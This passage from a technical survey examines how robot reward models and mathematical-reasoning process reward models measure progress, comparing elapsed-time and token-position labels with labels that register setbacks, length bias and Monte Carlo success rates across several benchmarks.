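About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt. The labelling rules give provisional credit during an attempt and withdraw it if the attempt fails. A model that gives no credit until the object is in place would miss both the rise and the fall, though withholding credit until then is a reasonable way to score the task.

Only 66 falls, from seven episodes, mark the loss of something the robot had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of them, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none, but seven episodes are too few to rank the models firmly.

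The direction test also leaves out every transition where the label stays flat, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving steady credit to a robot that is standing still. Such credit is one of the main errors in elapsed-time labels.

### Ranking finished attempts

The same models do much better when they only have to judge how an attempt ended. A clock is useless for this because it scores every finished episode as 1.

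In 28 tasks, the robot completed more of the task in some recorded attempts than in others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Flora-Rewarder, a robot reward model that also grades attempts from 1 to 5, did so 75% of the time.

Liang and colleagues then ranked all the attempts together and kept the top 10%, as a team might when filtering training data. In a random selection, 47% of the attempts would be fully completed, compared with 100% in Robometer's selection and 93% in RoboReward's. Although RoboReward is very good at selecting completed attempts, it is the worst of all the models at detecting the moment something goes wrong.

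VLAC-Cut shows the opposite pattern. It has the best falling F1 of the robot reward models, but it gave half of the 34 failed attempts in the first two suites a final score as high as a typical success. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol for 6%.

Judging the end of an attempt and detecting a setback in the middle require different abilities, which would explain these results. At the end, a model can compare the scene with the instruction, and the difference between an open drawer and a closed one is often plain. A setback is harder to detect because it may last a second, change a few pixels and leave the robot moving as before. A team can discard bad recordings by judging only how they end, but it needs to detect setbacks to remove the bad seconds from a good recording.

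### The same model with a different question

Liang and colleagues queried the general-purpose models in two formats. In one, the model receives two frames labelled "before" and "after" and must answer +1 or −1. In the other, it receives all the frames in order and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100. For the second format, they instructed the model not to force its scores to rise and told it that elapsed time alone does not establish completion.

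Even so, the models predicted far fewer falls when they received the whole video. This format raised precision and lowered recall for all seven vision-language models.

| GPT-6.1 Sol | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frames at a time | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| Whole video | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's overall scores are similar in the two formats, but its errors differ. When it is given two frames at a time, about two thirds of its alarms are false. When it is given the whole video, most of its alarms are real, but it misses three quarters of the setbacks. The whole-video format would work better for a robot that stops at every alarm, while a person reviewing recordings for possible mistakes might prefer the two-frame format.

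The format can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a falling F1 of 0.240 with the shuffled frames of Generative Value Learning, 0.305 with ordered frames and 0.329 with pairs. These results don't separate the effect of the extra context from that of the answer format, because the whole-video format allows "no change" as an answer and the pair format does not.

Liang and colleagues included 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing of the task. Given two frames at a time and no option to abstain, six of the seven vision-language models answered "rising" on 55% to 99% of transitions. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 did not have to choose a direction, but their scores still rose on 60% to 66% of these transitions. Many models therefore default to reporting progress when the view contains no evidence either way. Models that received the whole video mostly kept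 their scores constant.

More cameras help some models considerably. On 205 clips with three synchronized cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for detecting falling progress with paired frames rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received all three views. So some of the setbacks missed in the main test were probably hard to see from the one camera provided.

### Failures just before a human takeover

Most models tested on RRM-Bench-1K had not been trained on its tasks, so unfamiliarity could explain some of their errors. Gu and colleagues ruled out this explanation for five progress estimators by training each one on the tasks used to test it. They tested the estimators on simulated and real robots and reported scores on a 100-point scale.

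Their version of VOC takes two frames from a successful demonstration, adds up the model's scores for the frames between them, and checks whether the sum grows with the time gap. A model that returned the same positive number for every frame would score 100. The five trained models scored between 93.8 and 99.9.

Gu and colleagues measured failure detection using episodes in which a person took over from a failing policy. They compared a frame from shortly before the takeover with one from several seconds after it and calculated how often the later frame scored higher, which would be 50% by chance.

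| Model | VOC, simulated | VOC, real | Failure detection, simulated | Failure detection, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP's value function | 99.5 | 99.7 | 56.0 | 51.7 |
| TimeRewarder | 97.3 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| SARM | 93.8 | 99.7 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| STEAM | 99.7 | 99.6 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| ProgressFlip | 99.7 | 99.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

Only ProgressFlip, Gu and colleagues' own model, did much better than chance. RynnValue and VLAC, which were not trained on these tasks, scored between 48.8 and 51.1. Training on a task clearly improves VOC, but on this evidence it does little to help models detect real failures.

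ProgressFlip had an advantage because it was the only model trained on labels from takeovers, which also define the test. Its scores of 65 and 70 are still far from 100. They are lower than in the earlier comparison of ProgressFlip's parts because that comparison used frames immediately before the takeover, when the failure was further along.

The other models' scores did reflect some failures by a different measure. On the real robots, STEAM's average score shortly before a takeover was below its median for the episode in 67% of cases, compared with 85% for ProgressFlip. In simulation, however, STEAM's figure was 49%.

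### Does RoboValue agree?

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same models on 35 tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. People steered the robots through deliberate mistakes and recoveries, so the setbacks are clearer and better controlled than in RRM-Bench-1K, but less natural.

Three of their tests help show whether a model tracks task progress or only elapsed time. Cycle-VOC plays a successful episode forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. The model's scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the result is the average of the two halves' correlations with this expected order. A model that tracks only elapsed time gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, for an average of zero.

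Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC measured on long tasks in which the scene repeatedly looks the same. A model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score, so a high score does not prove that a model remembers what the robot has done.

In the recovery test, the robot makes a mistake, then either carries on without correcting it, corrects it, or tries and fails to correct it. A model passes an episode only if its scores move in the right direction at every stage. A score based only on elapsed time always fails because it rises during the initial mistake. Picking each direction at random, with equal odds, would pass about 17% of the time.

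| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock baseline, from the definitions | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 16.0 |
| Robometer | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 |
| RoboReward-4B | 82.8 | 44.2 | 81.5 | 3.1 |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 | 23.2 |

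TOPReward looks most like a clock. Its VOC is among the highest, but its Cycle-VOC of 25 suggests that its scores usually kept rising while the video ran backwards. RoboReward shows a milder version of the same pattern. Both benchmarks indicate that VOC can hide a failure to register lost progress, and that natural-looking setbacks are hard for these models. The best result on the recovery test was only 38.8, from a version of Robo-Dopamine that had received one demonstration of each task.

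Cycle-VOC and RRM-Bench-1K give different pictures of how serious the problem is for Robometer and RynnValue. Both models handle reversed video well in Cycle-VOC, but they had low falling F1 scores in RRM-Bench-1K. Cycle-VOC requires only a downward trend over half a video, during which the robot undoes the entire task, while RRM-Bench-1K requires the right direction every second. Robometer was also trained on reversed videos, which are very close to what Cycle-VOC tests.

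Robometer's Memory-VOC of 2.4 is a weakness, but it also shows that the model does not simply count frames, since a frame counter would have scored 100. Robometer seems to rely heavily on how the current scene looks, which lets it respond to a reversal but makes it misjudge progress when the same scene recurs at a later stage.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models follow the task they are given. They kept the video fixed and changed the object, action, placement or other requirement in the instruction. A model passed an episode if its score rose more with the original instruction than with any of the four altered ones. Flora passed 69.5% of episodes and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 46.7%. The Robo-Dopamine models passed at most 3%, even though the newest versions had both VOC and Cycle-VOC scores above 93. Their scores often rose by exactly the same amount regardless of the instruction. A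 model can therefore avoid relying on elapsed time and still not follow the task, if it only measures how closely the robot repeats a demonstration.

The two benchmarks mostly agree on final scores. In RoboValue, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each scored the successful attempt higher than the unsuccessful one in about 90% of comparisons. RoboReward-4B did so in only 28%, although it filtered recordings well in RRM-Bench-1K. Ties probably account for much of this difference, because RoboValue counts them as errors and a model that gives only five grades produces many ties.

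### Time labels or too few failures?

These benchmarks show which errors trained models make, but not why. One possible cause is the training label, since t/T rewards a model for scores that always rise. Another is the training data, since a model that rarely sees a dropped cup may not recognize one even if all its labels are correct. Models trained on time labels usually also see few failures, because time labels work best on successful demonstrations.

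Time labels cannot be the whole explanation. TOPReward is not trained on robot progress. It uses the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to the statement that the task is complete. Liu and colleagues removed the written timestamps from its input, but its scores still rose during reversed video. General-purpose models may have learned from ordinary videos and text that tasks tend to move toward completion.

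A shortage of failures cannot be the whole explanation either. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Only the successful attempts had t/T labels. For failures, the model learned which of two complete attempts was better, and that comparison does not show when an attempt went wrong. Robometer became very good at ranking attempts but still missed most falls in RRM-Bench-1K. RECAP's value function also learned from failed attempts, yet it detected failures at close to chance in Gu and colleagues' comparison.

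The most direct evidence comes from the *Event2Reward* experiments on four simulated tasks. Adding labels for stalls, setbacks and recoveries to time labels raised a policy's average success from 19.6% to 36.7%. Average success was 19.4% when Nie and colleagues added the same imperfect episodes but labelled only which attempt was better, and 19.1% when they kept the mixed sampling but switched off the labels for stalls, setbacks and recoveries.

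At least in this setting, failures helped only when the labels marked where the setback occurred. This agrees with the experiment by Cao and colleagues in which new labels made Robometer better at telling good execution from poor. But a policy's success is an indirect measure of a progress estimator, and the policies were tested on only four tasks. None of these studies trained one model on the same failures twice, once with time labels and once with state-based labels, and tested both versions on RRM-Bench-1K. VLAC-Cut's results are a reason not to expect too much from such an experiment. Its training included recordings of failures and recoveries with labels that could fall. This gave it the best falling F1 of the robot reward models, but it still missed 73% of the falls.

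## What do token counts and step length measure in mathematical reasoning?

A written solution is easier to observe than a robot folding a shirt, because every token is visible and a program can usually check the final answer. Effort still affects the scores in two ways, which need different remedies. Some developers label each point in a solution by its position, so the label is a count of effort. Others train a model on judgments of whether each step is correct, but the model still gives longer steps higher scores.

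### Position in the trace

The position label is older than reasoning language models. Thayer, Stern and Lelis (2012), in *Are We There Yet*, studied search algorithms, which solve a puzzle by generating possible states, called nodes, until they reach a solution. They defined progress as the number of nodes generated so far divided by the total the search will generate. This definition includes nodes in dead ends, so exploring a dead end counts as progress.

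One of Thayer and colleagues' estimators uses how close the current node appears to be to the goal, so its output can fall when the algorithm turns to a node further away. They treated these falls as errors and removed them by always returning the highest value so far. That is correct for predicting when a search will end, but it would remove the falls that step-level supervision needs as a signal.

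*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) applies the same definition of normalized time to written reasoning, with tokens in place of seconds. In a trace of m tokens, the token at position k has the label k/m.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of correct work, makes a sign error, and continues from it for 600 tokens. It then notices the error, goes back, and finishes in 400 more. The label is 50% when the error occurs and 80% when the model returns to that point. As with elapsed time, a mistake never lowers the label.

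The label also keeps rising after the model has found the answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model as a judge to find the first step of each trace that contained the correct answer. The median position of this step was 33% of the way through the trace for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Some later steps are still useful because they check the answer, but k/m gives them the same credit per token as needless repetitions of the same check.

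### One prefix, several labels

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same beginning, or prefix, can lead to traces of different lengths. After a 1,000-token prefix, a model might finish in another 1,000 tokens or another 4,000, so the prefix could be 50% or 20% of the full trace.

If both endings are equally likely, the average label is 35%. The average continuation is 2,500 tokens, however, and using that length gives a different answer:

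1,000/(1,000 + 2,500) = 29%

The average of the fractions is never lower than the fraction calculated from the average length. For example, finishing 1,500 tokens sooner than average raises the fraction from 29% to 50%, while finishing 1,500 tokens later lowers it only to 20%.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues define progress using the average length, but they train on the fraction completed in one recorded trace. A model that minimizes squared error on these labels would learn to predict 35%. A user who took that figure literally would expect 1,857 more tokens, when the true average is 2,500. Predicting the number of tokens remaining would avoid this error.

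To measure how much labels vary in practice, the researchers took 500 solutions from each of three small models, cut each solution at six points, and generated eight continuations from every cut. They calculated how far a continuation's label typically was from the mean label for its prefix. This distance is 15 percentage points in the example above, but it averaged 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. Most prefixes are therefore much less ambiguous than the example, although the averages include late cuts, where little can still vary.

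### Reading position from inside a model

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested whether the hidden state contains the token's relative position, k/m. They generated a trace for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions, divided k/m into ten equal bins, and trained linear probes to predict the bin. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained the probes only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of probes on a middle layer. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

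| Model | Traces up to 16,000 tokens | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

Most of the wrong predictions were close to the correct bin. The Qwen3-4B probe was off by an average of 1.1 bins on the shorter traces and 2.0 bins on the longer ones. Larger errors on longer traces are what one would expect if the probe had partly learned to recognize absolute position. Token 12,000 is always in the last quarter of a training trace that reaches it, but it is less than halfway through a trace of 30,000 tokens. The researchers warn that the labels may reflect token position and expected length, so the probes do not establish that a model tracks its progress on the problem.

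The type of a reasoning step is another clue to its position in the trace. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted pieces of reasoning into eight types, such as extracting facts from the problem, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer. As a control, the researchers predicted the type from relative position alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.94 for hidden states. Conversely, a probe that detects the statement of a final answer can predict that the trace is nearly over without measuring how much of the problem the model has solved.

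A model's hidden states at the start of a trace seem to carry little information about how long the trace will be. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan*, trained probes to predict total reasoning length on 12 tasks, and predictions from the first few hidden states were unreliable on most of them. The two clear exceptions were tasks in which the model works through a list, so the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the input. Predictions were poor on a task where the length depended on the path between two points in a graph, which is not immediately apparent from the input.

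### Pushing a model toward the end

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, fitted a single set of weights, θ, that predicts relative position from the hidden state h:

predicted position = θᵀh

They call θ the "thinking progress vector" and display its predictions as a loading bar. A recurrent network gave smoother and more accurate predictions, but it may only have counted tokens, just as de Boer and colleagues' recurrent networks counted video frames.

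The more informative experiment adds a multiple of θ to the hidden state, which raises the predicted position, and the model then writes its next token from the altered state. In one example, the model had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. The unmodified model kept expressing doubts about its approach and had reached no conclusion after 2,048 tokens. With the shift, it gave the correct answer, 720, after 806 tokens. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the method also improved accuracy, though a token limit like this one favours whichever version finishes sooner.

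The vector therefore affects what the model does, but adding it to the hidden state did not itself bring the seating problem any closer to being solved. The vector probably has more to do with how ready the model is to conclude than with how much work it has done. If the model's first approach had been wrong, the same shift might have made it stop before finding the mistake.

### A progress bar and its clock baselines

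Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to print a percentage after each paragraph of their reasoning. Because the percentages come at fairly regular intervals, a model could work out the next one from the spacing of the earlier ones. To discourage this, they hid earlier percentages at random during training, with a probability that rose to 50%. This reduced Qwen3-4B's average error on mathematics from 23.1 to 16.1 percentage points.

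They compared the trained models with predictors that use no information about the content of the reasoning. Three of these divide the current position by a typical trace length, which the researchers could calculate only after all the traces were complete. A fourth takes the model's previous percentage, infers the total length it implies, and moves the bar forward by counting tokens. The table gives the average errors on traces from the Qwen3-4B model trained with hidden markers. (Its mathematics error is 0.162 in this comparison.)

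| Predictor | Mathematics | Logic and spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained progress bar | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| Mean length of all traces | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| Mean length for the same dataset or task | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| Median length for the same dataset or task | 0.275 | 0.061 |
| Counting on from the previous percentage | 0.168 | 0.157 |

On mathematics, the trained progress bar is clearly more accurate than the three length-based predictors, but those are weak baselines. If the markers are evenly spaced, a bar that always reads 50% has an average error of about 0.25. The trained bar for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B had a higher error, 0.280.

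The last row shows a harder test, which is counting on from the previous percentage. This is almost as accurate as asking the model for a new percentage, so reading another paragraph improves the model's accuracy little on average. However, the models do not simply count, because their percentages sometimes fall.

On the puzzles, taken from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), every length-based predictor beat the trained bar, presumably because traces for the same type of puzzle had similar lengths. The model solved only 1.8% of these puzzles, yet its bar was about as accurate as on mathematics, because the error measures only how well the bar predicts the end of the text.

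### Steps left in a formal proof

Formal proofs allow a cleaner count of steps. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the state after each step is a list of goals left to prove. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an automated prover to search for proofs and labelled each state with the number of steps remaining on the shortest proof it found. Dead ends are not on that path, so they do not add to the count.

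The label still measures effort. It counts a routine simplification and a decisive idea as one step each, and a better prover might find a shorter proof and change every label.

George and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. It predicted the exact number of steps remaining 75.8% of the time when given the current goals and all the earlier steps, and 62.5% of the time when given only the current goals. They attribute the improvement to the earlier steps showing the strategy of the proof. But the earlier steps also show how many steps have been taken, and a proof that already has 15 is evidently a long one. The fewest steps needed to finish depends only on the goals that remain, so some of the improvement may come from the model using the number of steps already taken.

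They then used the predictions to choose which unfinished proof to extend next. The standard method picks the one whose steps the prover considered most probable. George and colleagues combined the two scores:

score = α × (step score) + (1 − α) × (probability score)

The step score is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. The search proved the following shares of a set of test theorems:

| Weight on predicted steps (α) | Theorems proved |
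|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The predicted step count is a useful supplement but a poor guide on its own, probably in part because the model was trained only on states from successful proofs. Like a robot model trained on time remaining only in successful recordings, it never learned that some states cannot lead to success.

### Tokens saved

A count of tokens can also register a wrong turn if it measures what a step saves as well as what it costs. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) defines the length progress of a step as

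L_before − L_after − (tokens in the step)

where L is the expected number of tokens still to come. Suppose the model with the sign error needed an average of 400 more tokens both before and after its 600-token detour. The detour scores 400 − 400 − 600 = −600, although k/m rose by 30 points. A 100-token step that shortens the rest of the solution by 300 tokens scores +200.

L_before already averages over everything the model might write next, so the model's steps score zero on average. The score is therefore an advantage, measured in tokens. It does not measure correctness, because a model can save many tokens by jumping to a wrong answer, so the method tracks the change in the chance of a correct answer separately.

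A related test is to compare continuing with starting again. In the earlier example, the model had written 1,000 tokens and needed an average of 2,500 more. If a fresh attempt would also take 2,500 tokens, the first 1,000 have not reduced the work remaining, even though the label is 29%. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, made this kind of comparison using equal total token budgets. After controlling for token budget and problem difficulty, Bulut found little support for earlier interpretations that reasoning traces contain breakthrough moments and that one can tell early on whether a trace will succeed.

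*UPAIR* (2026) uses less compute by measuring how much the hidden states are still changing. It treats the reasoning as stagnating when they change little. This could catch a model that is repeating itself, but hidden states presumably also change while a model follows a wrong line of reasoning.

### Longer steps with higher scores

The second fault can occur without a position label. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human correctness judgments that Lightman and colleagues collected, then tested whether the model's scores depended on how wordy a step was.

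For the test, Zheng and colleagues lengthened the steps of existing solutions without changing the reasoning, by writing each step twice or by having a DeepSeek language model rephrase it at greater length, with instructions to keep any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% of the longer versions kept the original meaning. The process reward model gave the longer versions higher scores. The researchers plot both sets of scores but don't state the average difference, so the size of the bias is easier to judge from its effect on which solutions the model selects.

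Their method, CoLD, makes three corrections:

- A length penalty subtracts a small amount for each token in the step.
- A second, smaller model, the bias estimator, learns to produce a score that follows length. Random changes to its input tokens make it hard for this model to use their meaning.
- Joint training updates both models together. It penalizes any correlation between the main model's score and step length, and rewards such a correlation in the bias estimator.

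The corrected score for a step is

(r − c) × b − αℓ

where r is the original score, b is the bias estimator's output (between 0 and 1), ℓ is the number of tokens, and c and α are constants. With c = 1.1, the first term is always negative, so a larger b lowers the score.

For example, suppose a 50-token step has r = 0.90 and b = 0.3, and a padded version of 120 tokens has r = 0.95 and b = 0.5. With α = 0.0001, the corrected scores are −0.065 and −0.087. The short version now ranks higher, although its original score was lower.

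Zheng and colleagues used the scores to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows averages over two sets of mathematics problems, with solutions from Llama-3-70B.

| Corrections | Correct answers | Average length of chosen solution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
| Bias estimator | 58.2% | 414 |
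| Bias estimator and length penalty | 60.1% | 315 |
| Bias estimator and joint training | 60.7% | 366 |
| All three | 61.5% | 258 |

The reduction in length partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Eight of the 16 solutions were artificially lengthened versions, so a model that stopped preferring them would choose much shorter solutions. Ordinary solutions contain less of this padding, so the reduction would probably be smaller for them.

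This problem affects the accuracy figures less, because lengthening a solution should not change whether its answer is correct. A gain in accuracy means the model chose better among solutions that differed in more than length. The gain was 3.6 points for Llama-3-70B but only 1.1 points for each of two smaller solvers. With the more capable Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on one problem set rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

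CoLD also did better on ProcessBench, which uses unpadded solutions and tests whether a model can find the first mistake in each one. It scored 60.9 out of 100, compared with 56.5 for another process reward model of the same size trained on the same human labels.

Removing the influence of length completely could go too far. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so some of the correlation between length and correctness is real, and joint training penalizes that part too. When they made the length penalty heavier by raising α from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy with Llama-3-70B fell from 61.5% to 53.7%, below the result with no correction.

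### Does more reasoning give better answers?

Longer reasoning would be a fair sign of quality if it reliably led to better answers. Some tasks do require it. When Xu and colleagues asked models whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list, models that answered without written reasoning did little better than chance.

Reasoning for longer than a task requires often adds nothing. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks, mainly because they checked too much and explored too many alternatives, with no gain in accuracy. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025) divides reasoning into three stages and places most correct answers in the second. Stopping at the end of that stage saved tokens and maintained or improved accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

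Length is an even worse guide when the traces come from different models. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on their 12 tasks. It was about as accurate overall as the general-purpose Qwen3 models, but it used about 1,000 characters of reasoning per problem, while they used more than 10,000.

### Telling a user how long to wait

Position labels are useful for predicting how long someone will have to wait. This was one of the original purposes: Thayer and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to let a search finish or change their request. A prediction of waiting time should include wrong steps, because they take as long as useful ones.

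Some reasoning is also regular enough that the token count tracks how much of the work is done. In the digit-counting task, a model that has checked half the list has done about half the work. A probe for the final answer doesn't show this progress. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%.

No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of progress in general. Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy proved this for database queries in *When Can we Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries*, where they showed that in the worst case no method can guarantee an estimate even moderately better than "between 0% and 100%". Typical cases are easier, and sampling a few continuations shows how uncertain a particular estimate is. For the prefix that may need another 1,000 or 4,000 tokens, a user would learn more from that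 range than from a progress bar at 29%.

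## Which labels in mathematics measure progress rather than effort?

A token count rises with every line a model writes. A better label measures how much each line raises or lowers the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a developer stops a model partway through a problem and has it finish the solution 16 times from that point, and 4 attempts reach the right answer. The developer repeats this test after each new step. After a useful substitution, 8 of 16 attempts succeed. The model then correctly restates an earlier result, and 8 attempts still succeed. After a small arithmetic slip, which the model often corrects later, 7 succeed.

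| Label | Useful step (4 to 8) | Restatement (8 to 8) | Slip (8 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | rises | rises | rises |
| Human judgment | positive | neutral | negative |
| Hard Monte Carlo label (any success) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft Monte Carlo label (share of successes) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Change in the success rate | +0.25 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Ratio of success rates, after to before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
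| Is the ratio at least 0.8? | yes | yes | yes |

### Correct, or correct and useful?

The human labels in the table record progress as well as correctness. They follow the instructions for PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. A step was positive if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and also moved towards the solution. It was neutral if it met every condition except the last, and negative otherwise.

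The researchers dropped most of that distinction when they used the labels. To score a solution, they multiplied the probabilities that its steps were acceptable, and they counted neutral steps as acceptable. This picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 77.4%, or four fewer problems, when they counted neutral steps as negative. A finished solution with some steps that make no progress is still right, so progress matters little for scoring finished solutions.

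The distinction between positive and neutral steps mattered more while people were building solutions. In an early phase of data collection, each solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive candidate. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made "frustratingly slow progress". Evidently, a model can choose a correct step every time and still continue for a long time with little progress.

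Adding up correctness labels can even reward this. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained only on step rewards solved the most problems (64%, up from 33% before training), but their solutions also strayed furthest from the reference number of steps. Multiplying each step's probability of being correct has the opposite bias, since ten steps at 98% each score 0.82 and twenty score 0.67.

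Correctness labels also handle recovery from errors badly. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the underlying rule explicit, counting every continuation as wrong once a solution contains an error. Under this rule, the model in the earlier example that made a sign error and then fixed it would still be labeled wrong at the end, whereas an elapsed-time label would never have fallen. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a more flexible scheme, in which a step that corrects an earlier mistake can be "good" and a correct but redundant step is only "OK".

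Such schemes work only if someone can tell which steps are useful. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied models that answer questions by searching for documents, and had a frontier model audit the step labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for whether a piece of reasoning added new useful information. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but usefulness appears much harder to judge than correctness.

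### Counting how often a solution still succeeds

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced human judgments with Monte Carlo labels. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer generates several completions of the solution from that step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Both definitions are still in use, for example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

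The soft label estimates value, which includes whatever the earlier steps achieved. In the example, the slip has a label of 0.44, although it did harm. A useful step in a less promising solution might raise the success rate from 0.10 to 0.30, but a search that keeps the steps with the highest value would keep the slip and discard the useful step.

The early gains from process reward models were modest. On a set of competition problems, a process reward model trained on hard labels chose correctly 47.0% of the time among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. An outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, reached 45.3%, and taking the most common answer reached 45.4%.

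In the clearest comparison of labels, from January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with Monte Carlo completions and once with a language model as a judge. They also trained a model on PRM800K. The table gives each trained model's score on ProcessBench, the error-finding test mentioned earlier, and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

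| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking for choosing right answers is the reverse of the ranking for finding errors. Choosing a right answer only requires predicting the outcome, which Monte Carlo labels measure, while finding an error requires judging the step itself. However, the differences in the last column are small, and none of the three models beat taking the most common answer (66.2%).

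Value labels also need a different rule for scoring a whole solution. Multiplying the soft labels in the example gives 0.50 after the useful step and 0.25 after the restatement, so the score halves even though the restatement changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while taking the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

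### The change, and who measures it

Subtracting the success rate before a step from the rate after it removes the credit for earlier work. This difference is an advantage, which Setlur and colleagues call progress. In 2024 they trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict it, and argued that it should be measured under a different policy, which they call the prover.

One reason is that a policy's own advantage adds no new information to ordinary training on outcomes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show how this works in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that has a model attempt a problem several times and compares each result with the group's average. Suppose three attempts begin with the same line and two of them succeed. Sullivan and Koller prove that, for a common version of the algorithm with one update per batch, training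 has the same effect as giving the shared line a reward of 2/3. That reward is a Monte Carlo step label, which GRPO applies implicitly.

The prover's strength determines how large a step looks. A simple way to make a stronger prover is to let the original policy try K times and keep the best attempt. If the choice is always right, a success rate of Q becomes

1 − (1 − Q)^K

The table shows how two useful steps would look to three such provers.

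| Success rate of the original policy | Change with 1 try | Change with 4 tries | Change with 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 | less than +0.001 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.25 |

With 32 tries, the prover nearly always solves the first problem with or without the useful step, so the step seems worthless. On the harder problem, a prover with one try is too weak to show much. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the scores to guide a search, in which a model proposes several next steps and continues from the best. For their smallest model, a prover with 4 tries worked better than one with 2 or 32. For their largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the large model as its own prover.

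The search combined the original policy's value with the prover's advantage. It was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and reached the same accuracy with between a fifth and two thirds of the computation. These results are for models from 2024, and the best prover would presumably be different for today's models.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, use a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and accept the step if the result is at least 0.8. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 then counts the same as a rise from 0.25 to 0.50. They trained the same process reward model with several labels and tested it on ProcessBench:

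| Rule for accepting a step | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Any completion succeeds | 73.2 |
| Success rate falls by no more than 0.5 | 74.3 |
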